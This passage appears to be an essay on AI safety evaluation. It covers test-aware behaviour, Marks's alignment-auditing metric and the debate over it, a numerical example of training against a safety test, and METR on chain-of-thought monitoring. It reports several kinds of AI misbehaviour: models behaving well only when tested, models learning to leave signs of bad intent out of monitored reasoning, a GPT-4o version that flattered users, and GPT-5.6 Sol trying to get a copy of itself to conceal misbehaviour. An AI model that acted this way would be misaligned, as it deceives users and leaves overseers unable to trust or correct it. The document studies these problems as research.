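More testing does not solve the Armstrong and Lear problems. If a system passes 1,000 randomly chosen tests, one can be 95% confident that it would fail fewer than 0.3% of tests of the same kind. This does not show how it behaves when it can tell that nobody is testing it. Some speech recognisers already transcribe differently when a recording sounds like the benchmark. They do so without any aim, and the result is a few wrong words, which a researcher can find by changing the recording. Such checks are harder to design for a system that reasons about whether it is being tested.

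### Marks and Ngo on a progress metric

Some safety researchers still want something like ImageNet. *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (Marks, 2025) proposes a metric for alignment auditing, which means investigating an AI system for hidden goals or harmful tendencies. Researchers first train a model to have a known flaw. An auditing agent, itself an AI system, then looks for the flaw many times, with and without a new tool. The tool is useful if the agent succeeds more often with it. In a first experiment by Anthropic researchers, the largest improvements seemed to come from tools for examining a model's internal workings and from a tool for searching its training data.

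Marks wants a metric because researchers in his field can't easily tell whether their methods work. They defer to a few prominent people, and they often learn how well a project went only from the reaction to the finished paper. DARPA had similar reasons for basing its speech recognition funding on error rates in the 1980s.

Marks also notes that his team had only one high-quality test model for open-ended audits, which took 8 to 12 months of one person's work to build. The team had to use it both to develop the agent and to test it, which a held-out test set is meant to prevent. Tools that find planted flaws may also do worse on flaws that arise by accident. To check this, Marks suggests testing agents on released models whose faults are already known, such as a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew because it flattered users.

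Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, strongly disagreed in the comments on the post. He argued that the greatest scientific advances introduce new ways of describing a subject, so nobody can say in advance which numbers they will improve. A physicist in Galileo's time who picked a measure of progress would not have picked one that led to relativity. Ngo wants young researchers to understand misalignment better than anyone else, and fears that they will instead optimise a proxy somebody else designed.

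Marks replied that solving a problem nobody else can solve is a good way to show that an insight is real, as the physicists who built the atomic bomb showed that they understood the atom. He also thought that Ngo had misread him as calling for metrics in general. Both agree that a bad metric is worse than none, because it leads people in the wrong direction. They still disagree about whether this metric is good, and whether anyone yet understands the field well enough to design a good one.

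Two other commenters addressed that more directly. Fabien Roger expects that a method will usually find a particular flaw either almost always or almost never, and that the best method will differ greatly from one flaw to another. He contrasts this with ordinary AI benchmarks, where progress on one often goes along with progress on others. If he is right, the ranking of auditing tools will not carry over from one flaw to another, and the metric will lack what made ImageNet useful. Ryan Greenblatt's main worry is that the test models will be too unlike the misaligned systems he considers most dangerous.

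The table compares the conditions that helped ImageNet with those of language-model benchmarks and of Marks's proposal, which ranks auditing tools.

| Condition | ImageNet in the 2010s | Language-model benchmarks | Marks's auditing metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitors start from the same data | Nearly always | No, training data differ and are often secret | Possible, if all tools face the same test models |
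| One task with one score | Yes | Often many tasks | Yes, if researchers agree on the test models |
| Competitors cannot tamper with the scoring | Yes | Yes for multiple-choice questions, not always for agents | Uncertain, since the auditor is itself an agent |
| The order holds on new data | Yes for web pictures | Less reliable when tasks disagree | Unknown, for lack of test models |

Marks's proposal does better on this comparison than a test meant to certify that a model is safe. Researchers can fairly easily verify that a tool has found a planted flaw, because they know what was planted. When a tool finds nothing in a new model, they don't know whether there was anything to find. For now, the most useful step would be to build several quite different test models and see whether the same tools do best on all of them.

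### Checking with a test and training against it

A developer can use a safety test to decide whether to release a model, or train the model until it passes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden flaw, and a test flags 80 of those 100 along with 45 of the 900 sound models.

If the developer discards every flagged model, 875 remain, and 20 of them (2.3%) are flawed. Suppose instead that the developer retrains the flagged models until they pass, and that this removes the flaw from 40 of the 80 flawed ones and teaches the other 40 to behave well only during the test. All 1,000 models now pass, but 60 of them (6%) are flawed, and the test can no longer detect any of these.

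| | Discard flagged models | Retrain them until they pass |
|---|---|---|
| Models left | 875 | 1,000 |
| Models left that pass the test | 100% | 100% |
| Flawed models left | 20 (2.3%) | 60 (6%) |

The figures are invented. In practice, nobody would know how many models had really improved, since the test results are the same either way. A second test not used in training could still catch some of the remaining flaws. Kaggle keeps some of its labels private for a similar reason.

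Discarding a model that fails a check is a much greater loss than the example suggests, because a developer usually has one model that took months to train, rather than a thousand to choose from. There is also no sharp line between checking and training. A developer who tries several training methods and keeps the one whose models pass is selecting for the test result, even if no model trains on it. Such selection did little damage to ImageNet's rankings, but the networks there could not hide their mistakes.

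METR approves of OpenAI's decision not to train against the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. A developer can monitor this text for signs of bad intentions, but penalising those signs in training could teach the model to leave them out without changing its behaviour.

For the same reason, METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's faults were easy to see. OpenAI had found and reported them, which suggests it would also notice more serious ones. If future models showed far fewer faults, METR might become more concerned, because the models could have learned to avoid detection. The incidents OpenAI reported already included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR adds that outsiders can't rule out such concealment with the usual pre-release tests, because they would need deep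 access to the developer's internal systems.
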